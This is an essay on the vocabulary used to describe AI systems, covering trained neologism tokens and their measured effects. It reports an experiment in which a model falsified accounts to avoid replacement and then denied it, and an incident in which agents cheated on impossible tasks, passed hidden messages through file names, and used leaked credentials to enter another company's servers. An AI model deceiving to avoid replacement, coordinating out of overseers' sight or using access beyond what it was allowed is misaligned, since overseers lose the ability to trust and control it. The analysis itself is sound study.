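In June 2022 Google put an engineer, Blake Lemoine, on leave after he published conversations with its chatbot LaMDA, which he considered sentient. Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, in *The Model Is The Message*, disagreed with him but thought the debate showed that reality "has outpaced the available language". They asked whether it is anthropomorphic to say that a light sensor has "vision", or whether vision should include every response to light, even photosynthesis.

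They suggested "synthetic language" for language that machines produce or interpret, and named several problems it might cause. One is the Ouroboros Language Problem, after the snake that eats its own tail, in which developers train new models on text from older models. Researchers later studied this as "model collapse", a term from which a newcomer can at least tell that something goes wrong. AI Humanist's *stolen verbal valor* describes Luciano Floridi and Anna Nobre's explanation for why new sciences tend to borrow words instead of coining them: an unfamiliar word doesn't help an audience already struggling with a new idea, and words from a respected field bring some of its prestige.

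In a 2024 paper, Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros assessed language models against three conditions for agency that Barandiaran had helped draw up in 2009. They found that the models don't meet the conditions of individuality and normativity, and only partly meet the condition of asymmetry. They proposed calling a system like ChatGPT a "linguistic automaton" or a "library-that-talks". Such a system can carry out tasks with a built-in purpose, like drafting a letter of complaint, without having any purpose itself.

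"Automaton" suggests clockwork that repeats the same movements, which is misleading for software that can write a different letter to every customer. "Library-that-talks" is more accurate, since the model's abilities come largely from what people have written. But unlike a library, a model can make up a name, such as Marion Starlight, and keep using it consistently.

Another of their coinages, "midtended" agency, is meant to fill a gap between "intended" and "extended", and it is a useful addition. A person who writes a shopping list extends their memory with paper, but the plan to buy eggs is entirely theirs. When a writing assistant finishes a sentence before the writer has decided what to say, and the writer accepts it, part of the intention seems to have come from the software. *Quasi-Sociality* (2023) looks for similar middle ground in conversations, and considers whether future language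 models might be junior participants in joint actions, perhaps like a toddler helping to bake a cake.

### Teaching new words to a model

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people need new words for the categories models use to sort the world, because these don't match human ones. For example, one team has already extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters.

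New names could also protect researchers from wishful mnemonics. In 2017 OpenAI found a unit in a neural network whose activity roughly tracked whether a review was positive or negative, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would label its concept "sentiment" with a small *M* for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has studied. They accept that people could manage with a long description in English, but argue that a word can also be used to form other words, as "house" is in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

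The researchers also developed a way to teach a language model a new word. A language model begins by converting each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers add a new token, write prompts that use it, such as "Give me a ~word answer", and pair them with answers that have the quality they want. They then adjust only the new token's embedding until such answers become more likely. Because the model's existing weights don't change, it works exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

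In one test, researchers asked the model Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it would find the right number only about 20% of the time. Random guessing would succeed 69% of the time after ten guesses. A word they had trained to mean "different from your last answer" made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

The researchers trained another word on answers that Gemma had scored highly, to learn which answers Gemma rates as good. The word had a modest effect on scores. Gemma gave an average of 3.8 out of 5 to answers that were "extremely" good in this sense and 3.2 to those that were "extremely not" good. When the researchers asked for an extremely not good tiramisu recipe, a cook would have expected a bad recipe, but Gemma refused to answer, saying that cooking with hazardous ingredients could cause harm. Refusals were often among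 its lowest-scoring answers.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues later trained words for seven qualities, using 700 questions for each (*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, 2025). They then asked the model what each word meant and tested each explanation by using it in the prompt in place of the word. The table shows how far each method moved the answers from the model's usual behaviour (0%) to that of the training examples (100%).

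| Quality of the answer | Trained word | Model's long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| A single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Uses "like" a lot | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refuses | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The long descriptions did well, though a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had condensed them from Gemma's answers to 12 questions. The single words were much less reliable, and some were odd. In an early trial, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced one-sentence answers. The researchers thought this was a mistake until they asked for "a lack answer" and the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym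 because people wouldn't take it to mean "brief".

Trained words can also work together. The researchers trained one for short answers, one for answers with more numbers, and one for answers that a Gemini model finds more probable, a quality that is hard to describe in English. The third word succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% with five examples in the prompt instead. For short answers, the examples did better, succeeding 92% of the time compared with 74% for the trained word. Other groups have extended the method. *Concept Tokens* (2026) found that a trained word for hallucination increased hallucinations when the prompt asserted it and reduced them when the prompt negated it. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) reports that a model sometimes made up further new words when asked to explain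 one.

Borrowed words may affect models more strongly than the reader experiments suggest they affect people. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (November 2026) tested how an English label for recklessness and a newly trained word changed three models' odds of giving a reckless answer rather than a safe one. The English label multiplied the odds by between 55 and 1.2 million. The new word multiplied them by about 2 to 5 on Qwen and had no effect on Gemma. On the third model, OLMo, any single word had a similar effect, even "thing". Writing "you die" in a prompt may therefore do much more than state a rule, and a newly trained word could state it more neutrally.

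These words can't replace "survive" in a newspaper, because each is a list of numbers that works in only one model. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* adds that nobody yet knows when a model will be able to explain what it has learned from examples.

### One event in four vocabularies

In an accounting experiment by Lu, Fang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro usually reported a false profit under threat of replacement. Many people would describe this by saying, "The model lied to avoid being replaced."

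| Vocabulary | Restatement | What it predicts | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaeger's "algorithm" | After a prompt that mentioned replacement, the algorithm produced accounts with a false profit | Very little about a new case | That the false figures suited the situation described in the prompt |
| Gowers's "want" | The model wanted to stay in use, meaning that its behaviour fits that aim, and reported a false profit | It will report honestly if honesty keeps it in use | How the prompt and the training produced the aim |
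| Chalmers's "quasi-" | The model quasi-desired to stay in use, and reported a profit that it quasi-believed to be false | The same, and it will give the true figure when that carries no risk | How easily another prompt might change these states |
| Shanahan's role play | The model played an employee who falsifies the accounts to keep a job | It will behave differently if the prompt suits a different story | That the files really changed, whatever part it was playing |

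Lu and colleagues tested the prediction about honesty by making each model's job depend on fairness. GLM-4.5 then stopped faking its reports, as expected if it wanted to stay in use. Gemini did not, so that description doesn't fit it, even though its reasoning mentioned being decommissioned. Somebody using Gowers's definition should look for another aim, such as showing the board a profit whatever happens. The mistake could be found only because saying a model "wanted" something leads to a definite prediction. The description "the algorithm produced accounts with a false profit" fits both models and would have fitted any other result.

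Chalmers's version is the best of the four at separating a lie from an error, because it includes what the model took to be true. The experiment doesn't test the rest of its prediction. Gemini denied changing the figures when the researchers asked afterwards, but it may still have treated an admission as risky. The researchers also didn't test the role-play description, which would require keeping the threat and rewriting the prompt in neutral language.

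### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Does it help people predict? | Does it avoid unearned implications? | Can people use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Algorithm" | Hardly | Mostly | Yes |
| Naming the technology | Yes for software with one job, less for chatbots | Yes | Yes |
| "Want", as Gowers defines it | Yes | Only for readers who know the definition | Yes |
| "Quasi-believe" and "quasi-desire" | Yes, mainly within one conversation | Yes, but they can sound like a denial | In specialist writing |
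| Role play | Yes, especially how wording affects the software | It can suggest that nothing real is happening | Yes |
| "Linguistic automaton" | A little | It suggests clockwork | With difficulty |
| Words trained into a model | Yes, and researchers can measure how well | Largely | Only in prompts to that model |

None of these does well on all three tests. Gowers's "want" comes closest for AI agents, but people usually repeat a word without its definition. A reader who sees "AI wants to kill us" in a headline won't know that Gowers excluded felt urges from his definition.

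Ordinary English often describes a single event better than any of the special terms. "The model reported a false profit after its prompt included a warning that it would be replaced if losses continued" needs no glossary and attributes no feelings to the model. But it describes only that event, not what the model is likely to do next. A word like "want" adds a guess that the model will keep behaving in ways that serve the same aim. The word is worth using when someone has checked that guess by changing the circumstances.

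### Wording that hides danger

People who worry about AI often object that cautious language makes dangerous software sound dull, and the Hugging Face incident is a good example for them. According to Cheung's account, which is based on a report by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on a test of hacking skills in July 2026. The test's makers estimated that 30% to 40% of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI had trained the agents to be very persistent, so those with impossible tasks kept looking for ways to cheat. One of them found that others were using the same store of software packages and that it could leave messages there in the file names. Its first message was a request for help, and about 1,200 agents eventually joined the message board that grew out of it.

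The incident could be accurately described as "algorithms wrote file names to a shared cache", which would alarm nobody. Someone who had thought of the agents as wanting to pass the test might have foreseen that they would look for ways to cheat when they couldn't pass fairly. Cheung calls this weak anthropomorphism, which treats software as human-like only to predict what it will do. Strong anthropomorphism treats software as human in every respect, which can make people complacent as well as fearful. For example, a strong anthropomorphist might assume that an agent wouldn't go to such lengths over a pointless test because a person wouldn't.

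Gowers is impatient with what he calls layer-1 arguments, which occur to people when they first think about a subject and already have well-known answers. Cheung counts "that's anthropomorphizing" among them, because people who say it object to a word without answering the claim about behaviour. Cheung is right about this reply, but it doesn't follow that a frank warning needs mental language. "The software used leaked credentials to enter another company's servers" contains none and is still alarming. Readers miss the danger when a description leaves out the effects, which can happen in any vocabulary.

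### Wording that shifts blame

In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, not a quantity inside a model, and that attributing it settles who has to answer for what happened. If a company persuades the public that its models are increasingly "agentic", blame for harm may move from the company to a neural network that nobody can question. They point out that in some languages the grammar marks who acted on what. Samoan grammar can mark a boy who threw a rock differently from a boy who fell, while an English speaker can use the passive to leave out the responsible person.

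Timaite and Castelle show that companies have a motive to call their systems agents, but not that doing so works. The die-roll experiments by Köbis and others suggest that people behave less honestly when a machine acts for them, but those experiments changed who reported the roll, not whether anyone called the machine an agent. Timaite and Castelle also go too far in calling it nonsensical to say that a system's agency is increasing. If one version of a product asks for approval before every payment and the next makes a hundred payments without asking, an auditor can count the increase. "Unsupervised payments" would be a clearer name than "agency" for what increased, and it would lead readers to ask who removed the supervision.

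Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, once made a comparison that bears on both objections (quoted in Willison, 2025). He imagined Ford publishing a paper on the long-term problem of the "car as an adversary". Asked what this means, Ford says it can't rule out that a car might decide to start running over crowds, and calls this a research challenge. The obvious question is why Ford is still selling the car. But the warning also depends on the word "decide". A car that steered towards crowds would be a much worse problem than one with faulty steering, which might hit anything, and engineers would need to look for it differently.

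A writer can name the company and still describe what the software did. An account of the Hugging Face incident might read, "OpenAI trained agents to be very persistent and gave many of them impossible tasks, and some of its agents used leaked credentials to enter another company's servers."
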